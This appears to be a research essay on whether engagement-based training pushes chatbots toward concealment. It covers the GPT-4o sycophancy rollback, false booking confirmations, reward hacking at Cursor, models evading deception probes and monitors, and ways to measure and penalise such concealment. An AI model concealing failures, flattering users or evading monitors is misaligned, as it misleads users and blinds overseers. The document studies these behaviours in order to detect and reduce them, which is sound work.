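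They tested one result on people, from the sales task. In 925 comparisons of product descriptions, participants preferred the trained Llama model's version 56.2 per cent of the time, close to the gain with simulated customers. This suggests that the simulated audience was a fair guide to which descriptions people like, but it is little evidence that people reward deception. Training raised the share of this model's sales pitches that GPT-4o flagged as misrepresentation only from 2.28 to 2.60 per cent. The human test used 49 product scenarios, so we would expect only about one of the trained model's descriptions to contain a misrepresentation, and people must have preferred the others for different reasons.

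### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

Real users judged the ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew for sycophancy. OpenAI finished releasing the update, a new version of GPT-4o, on Friday 25 April 2025. By Sunday, after two days of monitoring use and feedback, the company could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

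OpenAI believes the update's new thumbs signal, changes to how the model used its memory of each user, and fresher data together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial by itself.

For example, suppose an agreeable reply scores 0.3 points higher than a frank one on users' thumbs ratings, but 0.2 points lower on the main signal. If thumbs ratings make up 20 per cent of the total reward and the main signal makes up the rest, the agreeable reply's total is 0.1 points lower (0.2 × 0.3 − 0.8 × 0.2 = −0.1). If thumbs ratings make up half, its total is 0.05 points higher. The two replies tie at 40 per cent, so a developer could raise the weight on thumbs ratings in several steps that look harmless before training starts to favour the agreeable reply, despite its lower score on the main signal.

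OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of the tests it used to decide on a release measured it, so the company had no number to weigh against the good A/B results. The expert testers who felt uneasy were mainly concerned about tone and style. OpenAI has since promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and the A/B results are good.

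In this case, a metric outweighed scrutiny, but that doesn't show that the model learned to avoid scrutiny, since the flattery was plain enough for the company to reverse the update within days. The users in the A/B test may have noticed the flattery and enjoyed it, or taken it for a sincere opinion, as many participants did in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues. It's unclear from OpenAI's account which happened. Flattery may also seem pleasant in a single reply and become obvious only over many conversations, in which case a short test would be a poor guide.

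### User preferences after the rollback

OpenAI had trained GPT-4o on what users liked before the April update, according to a December 2025 Wall Street Journal article that Low (2025) reposted on a blog as *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*. Millions of times a day, ChatGPT showed users two replies and asked which they preferred. OpenAI used these choices to train GPT-4o, a method that staff called "local user preference optimization", or LUPO.

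According to people who worked on GPT-4o, early versions trained heavily in this way showed little improvement on the company's tests of science and reasoning. But they did far better than expected on LM Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena). One person described the effect on ChatGPT's daily users as a "wow" bump. Some staff warned that relying too much on these signals could make the model unsafe, but engineers kept using them in later updates.

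Approval therefore rose while measured ability hardly changed, as in the experiments by Wen and colleagues. They also measured whether people missed more errors, but the newspaper gives no evidence on how often GPT-4o's users noticed its mistakes, so those users may simply have preferred its style.

After the rollback, OpenAI said it had adjusted its training so that user feedback would not have too much influence. In August 2025 it released GPT-5, which it described as less effusively agreeable. Many users complained that it was cold, and the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. These users knew both models and wanted the warmer one back. For them, at least, recognising GPT-4o's manner did not reduce its appeal, so training on their reactions would not have rewarded a model for disguising that manner.

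By December 2025, OpenAI's priorities had shifted again. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) reports that Altman, the chief executive, told employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". He believed the company had dealt with the worst effects of this approach. A spokeswoman said OpenAI balanced user feedback with expert review and extensive testing.

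The same memo included a request for more personalization, according to the text Low reposted. A model that remembers its users can be more helpful, but it also has more of the clues the therapy chatbot used to single out susceptible users. OpenAI had found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases during the April episode, although it had no evidence of a general effect.

### Other products trained on reactions

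Companion chatbots were trained on engagement before ChatGPT's troubles. Chai Research, which runs a companion chatbot app, described its methods in a 2023 paper, *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*. Williams and colleagues noticed that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm had occurred on some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. In one case, a man who had been talking to a chatbot on Chai's app died by suicide.

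Williams and colleagues thought published screenshots of Chai's chatbot resembled the behaviour of their own trained models, and suggested that engagement training might have worked against the chatbot's safety training. A handful of cases can't show that it did. Few companies disclose how they train their chatbots, so nobody can compare the rate of such cases with and without engagement training. The screenshots also show open encouragement, which is a different problem from concealment.

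*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) reports a controlled test with real users. The researchers trained a model to predict which replies would receive a "Love" reaction, then used its predictions as part of the reward for a chatbot. They randomly assigned users to the original chatbot or to one of two versions trained with a moderate or high weight on these predictions. The chatbot received more Love reactions as the weight increased.

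The chatbot's tone became more positive and "bubbly", and the version with the highest weight began to end conversations unnecessarily. Nie and colleagues found that Meta's users often give a thumbs-up as they say goodbye, which may explain why ending a conversation was rewarded. An early goodbye also leaves users less time to ask a question that might expose a mistake, but the test didn't measure whether users missed more mistakes.

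Nie and colleagues found two further problems with predicting users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The ratio of thumbs-up to thumbs-down varied greatly between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a reward model could predict ratings from the type of conversation rather than the quality of the reply. The model also gave too much weight to how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation. If a score depends only on these factors, every possible reply to the same message gets the same score, so training can't favour one reply over another. Over a whole conversation, however, a chatbot might raise its score by steering users toward topics that attract more thumbs-ups.

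Coding offers a partial check on users' approval, because programs either work or fail. A daily.dev summary reports that when Cursor retrained its coding model on users' responses, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28 per cent more often, and users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. Most likely the code got better, but its faults could also have become harder to find. To tell which, Cursor would need to know how many faults later turned up in the code users kept.

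Cursor says that each attempt by the model to exploit the reward "essentially becomes a bug report". This was true of the invalid tool calls and the excessive questions because someone at the company noticed them. But a tactic that made bad code look finished would satisfy users, so it wouldn't lead to a bug report, at least until the code failed.

### Which findings show concealment?

The findings can be ranked by whether something went unnoticed and whether that raised the reward. The most direct evidence comes first.

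| Finding | What went unnoticed | Did this raise the reward? | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| False booking confirmations | The missing ticket, by the user | Yes, users rated admissions lower | Simulated |
| Talking users out of booking | The manipulation, by the filter | Yes, the filter removed conduct it recognised | Simulated |
| Cursor's invalid tool calls | The failed task, by the scoring system | Yes, the model avoided a penalty | Real |
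| Harm to 2% of users | The harm, by standard tests | No, the tests did not affect the reward | Simulated |
| Invented figures in posts | The errors, by readers without the article | Unknown, since no readers could check | Simulated |
| GPT-4o's sycophancy | Possibly the flattery, by some users | Unknown, since many users liked it | Real |

Even the first finding is somewhat uncertain, because users may like a cheerful "done" for reasons other than its hiding the error. Researchers could test this directly by showing the tool's error message to half the simulated users. If those users gave the false confirmation a thumbs-down while the others still gave it a thumbs-up, the difference would measure how much of the reward depended on users not knowing about the error.

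## How can a push toward concealment be measured?

User complaints can fall because a chatbot makes fewer false statements or because users notice fewer of them. Suppose users complain about 10 per cent of a booking chatbot's replies before a round of training and 4 per cent afterwards. The chatbot may have gone from misreporting bookings in 20 per cent of its replies to 8 per cent, with users noticing half of the false statements in each period. Or it may still misreport bookings in 20 per cent of its replies, with users now noticing only a fifth of the false statements instead of half.

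The complaint rate is the misconduct rate multiplied by the share of misconduct that users notice, so a developer has to measure both. The misconduct rate has to be measured by reviewers who can see everything relevant, including the tool's error message that was hidden from the user. They should check a random sample of all replies, because a sample of replies that drew complaints would leave out everything users missed. The developer can then look up how many of the false reports in the random sample drew complaints.

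Reviewing a few hundred replies is enough to detect a change this large. If reviewers checked 200 replies from each period, they would find about 40 false reports from before training, 20 of which had drawn complaints. If the chatbot improved, they would find about 16 false reports from after training. If it only became harder to catch, they would find about 40 again, but only 8 would have drawn complaints. Chance would rarely produce a drop from 40 false reports to 16, or from 20 complaints to 8.

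Satisfaction ratings cannot replace such a review. In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) had three people rate 150 conversations between simulated customers and AI agents. In 57.5 per cent of the conversations rated as satisfying, the agent had failed to do what the customer wanted. The failure rate for all 150 was 57.3 per cent, so the ratings carried almost no information about whether the agent had succeeded.

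Bodhwani and colleagues compared two kinds of language-model judge on a larger set of conversations, 40.2 per cent of which had failed. One was given the tool calls and the customer's goal, and 20.0 per cent of the conversations it approved had failed. The other was given neither and rated how the conversation felt, and 32.7 per cent of those it approved had failed. The judges also had different instructions, so access to the evidence may not explain the whole difference.

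A second monitor can help if reviews are too expensive. Hochberg proposes a "divergence test", which compares the monitor used in training with an independent one that has no influence on training or on the choice between versions. If the two catch shares d<sub>K</sub> and d′<sub>K</sub> of concealed cheating, and a share κ of all episodes contains such cheating, the independent monitor should flag more episodes by

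(d′<sub>K</sub> − d<sub>K</sub>)κ.

Suppose two monitors catch 20 and 80 per cent of concealed cheating, which occurs in 20 per cent of episodes. The shares of episodes they flag will then differ by 12 percentage points. If the cheating has stopped, the difference will be zero. The test assumes that the monitors are equally good at catching open cheating and never flag honest behaviour, since differences in either could also make their results diverge. If the same concealment evades both monitors, their results will match even though the cheating continues.

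A second check missed a lot in Hochberg's reanalysis of the coding models from *The Obfuscation Atlas*. Of 266 training runs, 119 received a low deception score from a probe on the trained model's activations. But in 75 of those, the model's pass rate was over 10 percentage points higher on the visible test than on the full set of tests. Hochberg then looked at the scores the same probe gave when the original, untrained model read the same outputs. This second check caught 42 of the 75, and a developer could find the other 33 only by running the full tests.

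### Measuring the reward gap

An audit like this can show that concealment has increased, but not that the engagement signal caused the increase. To show that, researchers need to measure the difference in reward between replies that conceal something and replies that don't.

Researchers first have to define the trait they want to measure, for example as not telling the user that a booking failed. It helps to count omissions and false claims separately, because the reward may favour only one of them. Researchers should also confirm that the trait conceals something, by asking readers of each reply whether they think they have a ticket.

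The next step is to write pairs of replies to the same failed booking that match in length, tone and offers of help, and differ only in whether they mention the failure. The engagement signal then scores both replies. A reward model trained on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can score them without misleading any real customers. Testing on live users would be more direct, but each user could react to only one reply, and the company would have to mislead half of them.

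The average difference within pairs estimates the reward gap. Finally, the researchers apply increasingly strong selection or training to the model's ordinary replies and check whether concealment becomes more common where the gap is positive and less common where it is negative.

Shapira and colleagues carried out most of this procedure for sycophancy. They took factual questions, such as whether muscle can turn into fat, and added a remark showing that the user believed a wrong answer or doubted a right one. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user's view and 64 when told to be accurate. Public reward models then scored all 128.

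On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts, the reward models gave higher scores on average to answers that agreed with the user's mistake than to answers that corrected it. The share was similar for all three models, although the largest had more than ten times as many parameters as the smallest.

To test the effect of selection, Shapira and colleagues had a different model write new answers and let the reward model pick the best of N. As N grew, the winning answer agreed with the user more often on prompts with a positive gap and less often on prompts with a negative gap. The gap came from answers that another model had written to order, so the result shows that such answers can be used to predict how selection will affect ordinary ones.

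The study measured sycophancy, but an answer can agree with the user without hiding anything. Shapira and colleagues also did not control for length or emotional tone. The two sets of instructions probably changed the style of the answers, so the reward models may have given higher scores for an encouraging manner rather than for agreement. This problem would matter more in a study of concealment, because a reply that reports a failed booking is almost bound to be gloomier than one that doesn't. Researchers could estimate the effect of tone separately by comparing cheerful and subdued replies about successful bookings, where both can be equally true.

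An average over all users can also hide a gap that exists for only a few, such as the susceptible users whom the therapy chatbot singled out. Researchers should therefore estimate the gap separately for groups of users wherever the model has information that distinguishes them.

### How precise is the estimate?

Suppose researchers score 400 pairs, and the concealing reply scores 0.12 higher on average, with a standard deviation of 0.9 across pairs. The standard error is 0.9/√400 = 0.045, so the 95 per cent confidence interval is

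0.12 ± 1.96 × 0.045, or about 0.03 to 0.21.

The gap is probably positive, but its size is uncertain, and training magnifies that uncertainty. In the booking example from the drift theorems, concealment started at 20 per cent and β was 5. Training would raise concealment to about 23 per cent if the gap were 0.03, and to about 41 per cent if it were 0.21.

The calculation treats the 400 pairs as independent. If the researchers wrote 20 pairs for each of 20 situations, pairs about the same situation would tend to have similar scores. With a correlation of 0.2 between them, the 400 pairs would be equivalent to only about 83 independent ones. The interval would then run from −0.07 to 0.31, so even the direction of the gap would be uncertain. Writing one pair for each of 400 situations is better.

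Researchers need about 440 independent pairs to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true gap of 0.12, and about four times as many if the gap is half that size.

The rare, very high scores that dominate under heavy training are also easy to miss. If one concealing reply in a hundred earns such a score, a sample of 64 concealing replies will include no such score about half the time. The estimated gap may then be accurate for light training but have the wrong sign for heavy training.

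### When the judge makes mistakes

In matched pairs, the researchers know which reply conceals the failure because they wrote it that way. For a model's ordinary replies, somebody has to judge whether each one conceals a failure, and mistakes in those judgments distort the gap.

Suppose 20 per cent of replies conceal something. A judge catches 70 per cent of these and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. The judge then flags 18 per cent of all replies, 14 per cent correctly and 4 per cent wrongly. So about 78 per cent of the flagged replies really conceal something, as do about 7 per cent of the unflagged ones. If the judge's mistakes have nothing to do with the reward, a true gap of 0.12 shrinks to

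(0.778 − 0.073) × 0.12 ≈ 0.085.

The judge's mistakes may well be related to the reward, since a reply that fools the judge may also fool the users who provide the reward. In the table below, frank replies earn 0 on average and the true gap is always 0.12, but the concealing replies that the judge misses earn more in each successive row.

| Average reward of caught replies | Average reward of missed replies | True gap | Measured gap |
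|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.085 |
| 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.12 | about 0 |
| −0.15 | 0.75 | 0.12 | −0.17 |

In the last row, the researchers would conclude that the reward discourages concealment, when it only discourages the kind their judge can recognise. A larger sample would make them more confident in this mistaken conclusion.

If we know a judge's error rates, we can correct its estimate of how common concealment is. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a standard formula, in which sensitivity is the share of true cases that the judge flags and specificity is the share of other cases that it leaves alone:

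corrected rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

For the judge above, this gives (0.18 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.20, which is the true rate. But the correction stops working if training changes how easy the replies are to judge. Suppose the model still conceals something in 20 per cent of replies, but the judge now catches only 40 per cent of them. The judge flags 12 per cent of replies, and the formula with the old error rates gives about 11 per cent. Concealment seems to have fallen by almost half, when it has only become harder to detect. A developer who counts complaints could make the same mistake.

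Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that a judge's error rates can differ widely depending on which model's answers it grades. Fiedler measures a judge's quality by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that does no better than chance. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on another's. In the same case study, using the same error rates for two models produced a confident estimate that the less accurate model was better. Reviewers should therefore recheck the judge against cases with known answers after each round of training.

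The judge in the worked example scores 0.65 on Fiedler's measure, but that may be generous. In *Seamless Deception* (2026), ten computer science graduate students tried to tell whether a model was hiding its knowledge of athletes. They were right 64 per cent of the time when a prompt had told the model to hide it, and 70 per cent when the model had been trained to. If half of the examples involved hiding, those figures correspond to scores of about 0.28 and 0.40. The students often disagreed with each other. But they saw only the model's prompts and answers, and a reviewer who can look up whether a ticket exists has a much easier job.

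### Estimating the gap from platform logs

A social media platform has records of millions of posts and reactions, but the posts weren't written in matched pairs. Biologists face a similar problem when they study which traits help wild animals survive. *The Measurement of Selection on Correlated Characters* (Lande and Arnold, 1983) introduced a method based on multiple regression that biologists still use.

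They start with each animal's relative fitness w, its survival or reproduction divided by the population average. For posts, w could be a post's engagement divided by the average engagement. The regression relates w to several traits at once:

w = a + b<sub>1</sub>z<sub>1</sub> + b<sub>2</sub>z<sub>2</sub> + … + error.

Each z is a trait, usually measured in standard deviations. Each b is a selection gradient, the change in relative fitness associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in that trait when the other measured traits stay the same. Lande and Arnold applied the method to sparrows and to bugs caught in storms. Svensson (2023) recounts in *Phenotypic selection in natural populations* that the gradient for the bugs' wing length was −0.74, so bugs with wings one standard deviation longer had 74 per cent lower relative fitness when the other measured traits were equal.

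The method is closely related to the covariance formula for training. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) starts from the Price equation, which biologists use for any kind of selection. If selection changes only how common each variant is, the average of a trait z changes by Cov(w, z). In KL-regularized training, w is exp(βr)/Z, and substituting this gives the first theorem of Shapira and colleagues. The full equation has another term for changes in the variants themselves, such as when an update alters replies other than the one it rewarded.

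With two traits, the covariance for the first one splits into a direct and an indirect part:

Cov(w, z<sub>1</sub>) = b<sub>1</sub>Var(z<sub>1</sub>) + b<sub>2</sub>Cov(z<sub>1</sub>, z<sub>2</sub>).

Let z<sub>1</sub> be concealment and z<sub>2</sub> a confident tone, each with variance 1, and let their correlation be 0.5. Suppose concealment has a covariance of 0.10 with engagement, and confidence 0.20. Solving the two equations gives b<sub>1</sub> = 0 and b<sub>2</sub> = 0.20. Users reward confidence and don't care about concealment, but selection still makes concealment more common because confident posts tend to conceal more.

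The covariance predicts whether concealment will spread under selection. The gradient is closer to showing whether the metric rewards concealment itself, and therefore whether making concealment easier to notice would help. In this example it would not help, and the platform would instead have to stop rewarding the confident tone.

A gradient estimated from logs can still be wrong, because the regression controls only for measured traits. In Svensson's example, male birds in good condition might grow longer tails and also attract more mates, so long tails seem to help even if females ignore them. Likewise, a breaking news story may bring more readers and also make writers careless about admitting what they don't know. Popular authors and posts that the algorithm happened to rank highly cause the same kind of problem. Logs may also omit posts that the platform removed, just as the Twitter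 bot experiment omitted suspended accounts when it compared followers.

Researchers can also control for too much. If they add the number of user reports to the regression, they compare concealing and frank posts that drew equally many reports. But concealment may be rewarded because it reduces reports, in which case the regression would remove the effect they were looking for.

Matched pairs of replies can show whether engagement metrics favor concealment, because the replies in each pair differ in only one trait. Malte Andersson used a similar method with long-tailed widowbirds. He cut and glued males' tails to change their length, and found that males with longer tails attracted more mates. Logs are most useful for finding traits worth testing this way, and for checking afterwards whether the effect also appears in ordinary use.

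### Varying the chance of being noticed

Even an accurate measurement of the gap doesn't show how the gap will affect what a model learns. Researchers have to train models to find that out, and the most informative thing to vary is the chance that someone notices the misconduct or the size of the penalty when they do.

In the booking case, researchers could show the tool's error to the user in some training conversations and hide it in others. Suppose an honest report of failure gets a thumbs-up 40 per cent of the time, whether or not the user sees the error, while a false "done" always gets a thumbs-up when the error is hidden and never when it is visible. The false reply earns more reward on average when the error is visible less than 60 per cent of the time. Researchers could train separate models with the error visible in none, 30, 60 or 90 per cent of conversations, and look for a switch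 to honesty at around 60. If the models still made false reports when trained with the error visible in 90 per cent of conversations, the users' ignorance could not be the main reason that such reports earned reward.

The model must not be able to tell which users can see the error, or it may learn to be honest only with them. Informed reviewers should then test all finished models under the same conditions. Otherwise, a model trained with visible errors might seem worse only because people catch it more often.

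Researchers could instead vary the penalty for being caught while keeping the probability of being caught fixed. If the reward favours concealment, a moderate penalty should reduce misconduct by less than it reduces the share of misconduct that users notice, as in the worked example with misleading posts. A penalty large enough to make honesty the best option should reduce both.

One training run per condition is not enough to measure a push toward concealment. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, trained a small language model 20 times with the same procedure on arithmetic puzzles. They rewarded it only for solving the puzzles, with no direct reward for admitting or hiding failure. The finished models solved between 34 and 49 per cent of the test puzzles, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26 to 90 per cent.

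Fixing the random seed did not remove the problem. When Feng and colleagues kept the seed and data the same and changed only how the computer grouped its calculations, tiny rounding differences moved the admission rate anywhere from 19 to 85 per cent. They also ran eight tests in which they saved a model halfway through training and continued from that point ten times. In the most variable test, the final admission rates ranged from 11 to 88 per cent.

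The range across the 20 runs suggests a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points. Two runs under identical conditions would then typically differ by almost 20 points, so a researcher who trained one model with visible errors and one without could easily mistake chance for an effect. The researcher would need about 12 runs per condition to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of 20 points, and more than 40 per condition for a difference of 10 points.

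Fewer runs may be enough when the reward depends directly on disclosure. Feng and colleagues found that how often models used the phrase "Thanks for the question" also varied between runs, from never to 90 per cent of the time, when nothing in training determined when to use it. After they tied the phrase to a marker in the prompt, 19 of 20 runs followed the rule perfectly to the end. A strong incentive to conceal might similarly produce consistent results, while the effect of a weak one could be hard to distinguish from the differences between runs.

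### Deceptive outputs and deceptive mechanisms

Even if all of these measurements showed that an engagement signal rewards concealment and that training on it makes concealment more common, it would still be unclear what happens inside the trained model. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) illustrates the difference with a system that flips two coins. The first determines whether it trades on inside information, and the second determines whether it admits having done so. A quarter of the time, the system trades and denies it. That output is deceptive, but the two flips are independent, so nothing in the system chose the denial in order to mislead anyone.

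The reward gap depends only on outputs, so it would be the same for this system as for a scheming trader. But training could make the system's denials depend on whether it has a trade to hide, even though the training algorithm only reweights random combinations of trading and denying. Suppose the reward is 1 for trading and denying it, and 0 for the other three combinations. By the drift formula with β = 2, the trained system would deny trading after 88 per cent of its trades, but only half the time when it had not traded.

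Shkolnikov tested whether two existing language models' answers depended on what another party already knew. The models played a trading agent that had used a tip about a merger and had to answer a manager's question about it. When the prompt said that the manager did not know about the tip, one model's preference for the concealing answer was 33 percentage points higher, and the other's was 13 points higher. This difference is better evidence of a deceptive mechanism than a false answer would be, because concealing the tip could mislead only a manager who didn't know about it.

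The size of the effect depended heavily on how the question was worded. The differences were 59 and 25 points with positive wording, but only 8 and 1 with negative wording. A measure of concealment based on a single question may therefore reflect the question's wording as much as the model's behavior.

The test also couldn't show where the strategy came from. Shkolnikov gave the models a reason to conceal the tip, and their preference for concealment was 48 and 24 points stronger when they were also told how to do it. Much of the concealment in such an experiment may therefore come from whoever wrote the prompt, and some of the rest from stories about dishonest traders in the training data. None of the experiments established that a model had a deceptive goal of its own.

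Replies that researchers write to order for a reward-gap study show what would score well on the metric, but not how often the model would produce such replies without being told to. Measuring that frequency requires many samples of the model's ordinary output. Shkolnikov found that random sampling sometimes led models to give a false answer even though they assigned a higher probability to the true one.

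A developer can decide whether to change a reward without knowing which mechanism is at work, but the mechanism matters for predicting what the model will do in new situations. A model that has learned to say "done" after every booking will say it to everyone, but a model that responds to what the user knows may be honest whenever it expects someone to check.

### Has anyone measured it?

Nobody appears to have published a study that measures concealment in this way on a real engagement signal. The closest studies each lack part of this. The flight-booking experiment used simulated users. The human evaluators who accepted more wrong answers after a model was trained were paid to find mistakes. Velez and colleagues' covert and open replies to the same messages were close to matched pairs, but they were scored by a reward model rather than by users.

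Companies that train on user feedback are in the best position to measure a push toward concealment. A company whose chatbot uses tools already has a log of every failed call and, for some of them, the user's rating of the reply that followed. Reviewers could sort those replies by whether they reported the failure, and a regression would give a first estimate of the difference in ratings. The company could then write a few hundred matched pairs of replies, one reporting the failure and one falsely confirming success, and score them with its own reward model without showing any false confirmations to customers.

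Outsiders can score the same pairs with public reward models, but the ones Shapira and colleagues used were trained on people's comparisons of answers. A gap in those scores would not show how users react when they believe a reply and close the window.

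## Which changes to the reward weaken the incentive?

A company that finds its users' ratings favour false booking confirmations could stop training on the ratings, but it would lose the information they contain about helpful replies. Filtering the training data leaves in whatever the filter misses, as Williams and colleagues found. The other options are to add a check to the reward, to collect users' reactions later, or to change how the reward depends on what people notice.

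### Auditing a random sample

In an audit, reviewers who can see everything relevant check a random sample of outputs, and the developer subtracts a penalty from an output's reward if the reviewers find that it hides something. Because the sample is random, an output that looks innocent enough to draw no complaints is no less likely to be checked.

Let a be the share of outputs that the developer audits, d the share of hidden faults that the reviewers find, and P the penalty. Hiding then costs a × d × P points on average. In the example of the misleading posts, hiding earned 1.4 points more than honesty, so honesty becomes the better option when

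a × d × P > 1.4.

If the developer audits 5 per cent of outputs and the reviewers find every fault, the penalty must exceed 28 points. If they find half the faults, it must exceed 56. If they also wrongly flag 10 per cent of honest posts, those posts are penalised too, and the penalty must exceed 1.4 / (0.05 × 0.4) = 70.

An imperfect audit also leaves a smaller incentive to hide faults from reviewers. Suppose 5 per cent of posts are audited, the penalty is 60, and reviewers recognise one kind of hidden fault only 30 per cent of the time. Posts with that fault lose 0.05 × 0.3 × 60 = 0.9 points on average and still score half a point more than honest posts. The developer can estimate the detection rate, d, by planting known faults in the sample, but training may have favoured faults that are harder to find than the planted ones.

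Large, rare penalties also make learning erratic. If a batch of training data contains 20 concealing outputs, there is a 36 per cent chance that the audit selects none of them, in which case training on that batch will reinforce concealment. The developer can avoid this by training only on audited outputs. The penalty then needs to exceed just 1.4 points, or 2.8 if reviewers find half the faults, but the model has a twentieth as much data to learn from.

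How much work an audit takes depends on the task. Software can check each "done" from a booking chatbot against the tool's log, so auditing all its replies might take little work. To check a post about the news, a person has to read the sources.

### Asking for the rating later

A user who rates a chatbot before acting on its advice has to guess how things will turn out, and the chatbot's words influence that guess. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025) proposes asking for the rating after the rater has seen the consequences. Real consequences take time and can hurt people, so the method uses a language model to simulate them.

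Even an inaccurate simulator removes the incentive to exaggerate, as long as it isn't given what the chatbot told the customer. It may be wrong about which televisions have a sharp picture, but the chatbot can't improve the simulated outcome by exaggerating.

Liang and colleagues tested the idea mainly on a shopping chatbot. The chatbot could see the features of three products, but the customer could not. Buying a product that lacked a required feature scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. Buying a suitable product scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when a suitable product was available for $400 scored 0.8.

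Training a model on immediate ratings from simulated customers raised their satisfaction, but the true value of their choices fell below zero. One model trained this way told a customer who needed an 8K television that two of the three televisions on offer had 8K resolution, when none did, while the version trained on ratings given in hindsight said that none did.

Two hundred people then each shopped with one of the two kinds of chatbot and rated it before and after learning how their purchase turned out.

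| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the choice (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

An A/B test scored on the first rating would have shown almost no difference between the chatbots. The second rating showed a clear difference. However, the study used only ten shopping scenarios, with replies generated in advance, so the gap might have been larger or smaller with a different ten.

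People who bought nothing received no further information before their second rating, so they would not have found out if a chatbot had wrongly told them that no product met their needs. For the same reason, a second rating would not penalize a booking chatbot that talked users out of booking.

A later rating helps only with faults that users have discovered by then. Under the approval rates assumed in the proposed experiment with visible errors, admitting a failed booking earns more reward than hiding it if over 60 per cent of deceived users have discovered the truth when they rate. Waiting until the day of the flight should therefore favour honesty about bookings, since nearly everyone has discovered a missing ticket by then. A delay does little about an invented casualty figure in a post, because hardly anyone ever discovers it.

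Platforms could approximate hindsight by surveying users a month later or checking whether they come back. These measures would detect some regret, but they would still reward whatever users never learn about.

Delay is also a practical problem. If a fault took a week to surface, Cursor, at its fastest pace of retraining, would have produced more than thirty newer versions by then. A user's satisfaction over a month also depends on hundreds of replies, and the developer can't easily tell which of them caused it. Simulation avoids both problems, but if the simulated outcomes never include the discovery of a fault, the simulator will reward the fault just as a user who didn't know about it would.

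### Penalising concealment directly

If a detector can recognise concealment, the developer can subtract a fixed penalty λ from the reward of each reply that conceals something. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest λ that stops training from making a trait more common. The trait they study is agreement with a user's false belief, but the algebra is the same for concealment.

Let m<sub>1</sub> be the average of exp(βr) over the starting policy's concealing replies, and m<sub>0</sub> the same average over its frank ones. Training multiplies the odds of concealment by m<sub>1</sub>/m<sub>0</sub>. A penalty of λ multiplies them by exp(−βλ) as well, and the two factors cancel when

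λ = (1/β) log(m<sub>1</sub>/m<sub>0</sub>).

If this number is negative, training would make concealment rarer even without a penalty, so the penalty is zero. The paper's Theorem 6 states this and adds that, of all the policies that keep concealment from growing, the penalty produces the one closest in KL divergence to what ordinary training would have produced. The penalty changes the balance between concealing and frank replies but not the preferences within each group, so the model still learns to be clear and polite.

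If every concealing reply earns exactly 0.12 more than every frank one, m<sub>1</sub>/m<sub>0</sub> is exp(0.12β), and the penalty is 0.12 for any β. In the booking example, this penalty keeps concealment at 20 per cent, where it would otherwise have risen to 31. The theorem's penalty is only large enough to prevent an increase. Halving concealment to 10 per cent at β = 5 would take a penalty of about 0.28.

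When rewards vary within each group, the right penalty depends on the optimisation pressure. In the earlier example, frank replies always earned 1, while one concealing reply in a hundred earned 3 and the rest earned 0. The formula then gives a penalty of 0 at β = 1 and about 0.47 at β = 3. A developer who set the penalty in a trial run at β = 1 and then trained at β = 3 would therefore have no protection.

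The formula also gives a different penalty for each prompt, which takes a lot of computation and may not carry over to new prompts. Shapira and colleagues suggest a single penalty that keeps the average rate of concealment from rising. Suppose the reward gap is 0.24 on half the prompts and zero on the rest, with concealment starting at 20 per cent on all of them and β = 5. A single penalty of about 0.14 holds the average at 20 per cent, but concealment rises to 29 per cent on the first half and falls to 11 per cent on the second. A chatbot that singles out susceptible users could therefore get worse for them without raising the average.

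Shapira and colleagues have not tested the minimal penalty in training. They point to a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman, in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection. This result supports penalties in general, but nobody has shown that the minimal penalty preserves more of the benefits of training than a cruder one.

The penalty depends on a detector, and any practical detector makes mistakes. Shapira and colleagues warn that optimising against the detector risks exploiting its systematic mistakes. The penalty reduces the reward only for concealment that the detector catches, so training can shift toward concealment that it misses. The developer needs another way to find out whether this has happened, such as an audit by people who don't rely on the detector.

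### Taking suspicion out of the calculation

A developer can also leave out of training any reward that a system would gain by changing what people notice. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) describe a general method for this in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They call a part of the world, such as a person's political beliefs, a "delicate state" if it is easy to manipulate and hard to write a good reward for. The agent should pursue its reward without using the delicate state as a means of getting it.

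Let Z be the delicate state. The developer computes the reward each possible action would bring if Z took the value it would have had under some default action. An action can still raise the reward in any other way, but not by changing Z.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent hurrying to an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path. The agent can push the person into the river. An ordinary agent does so and earns 10 points. An agent that computes its reward as though the person were still on the path gains nothing by pushing, so it takes the long path. It will use the short path if the person falls in by accident.

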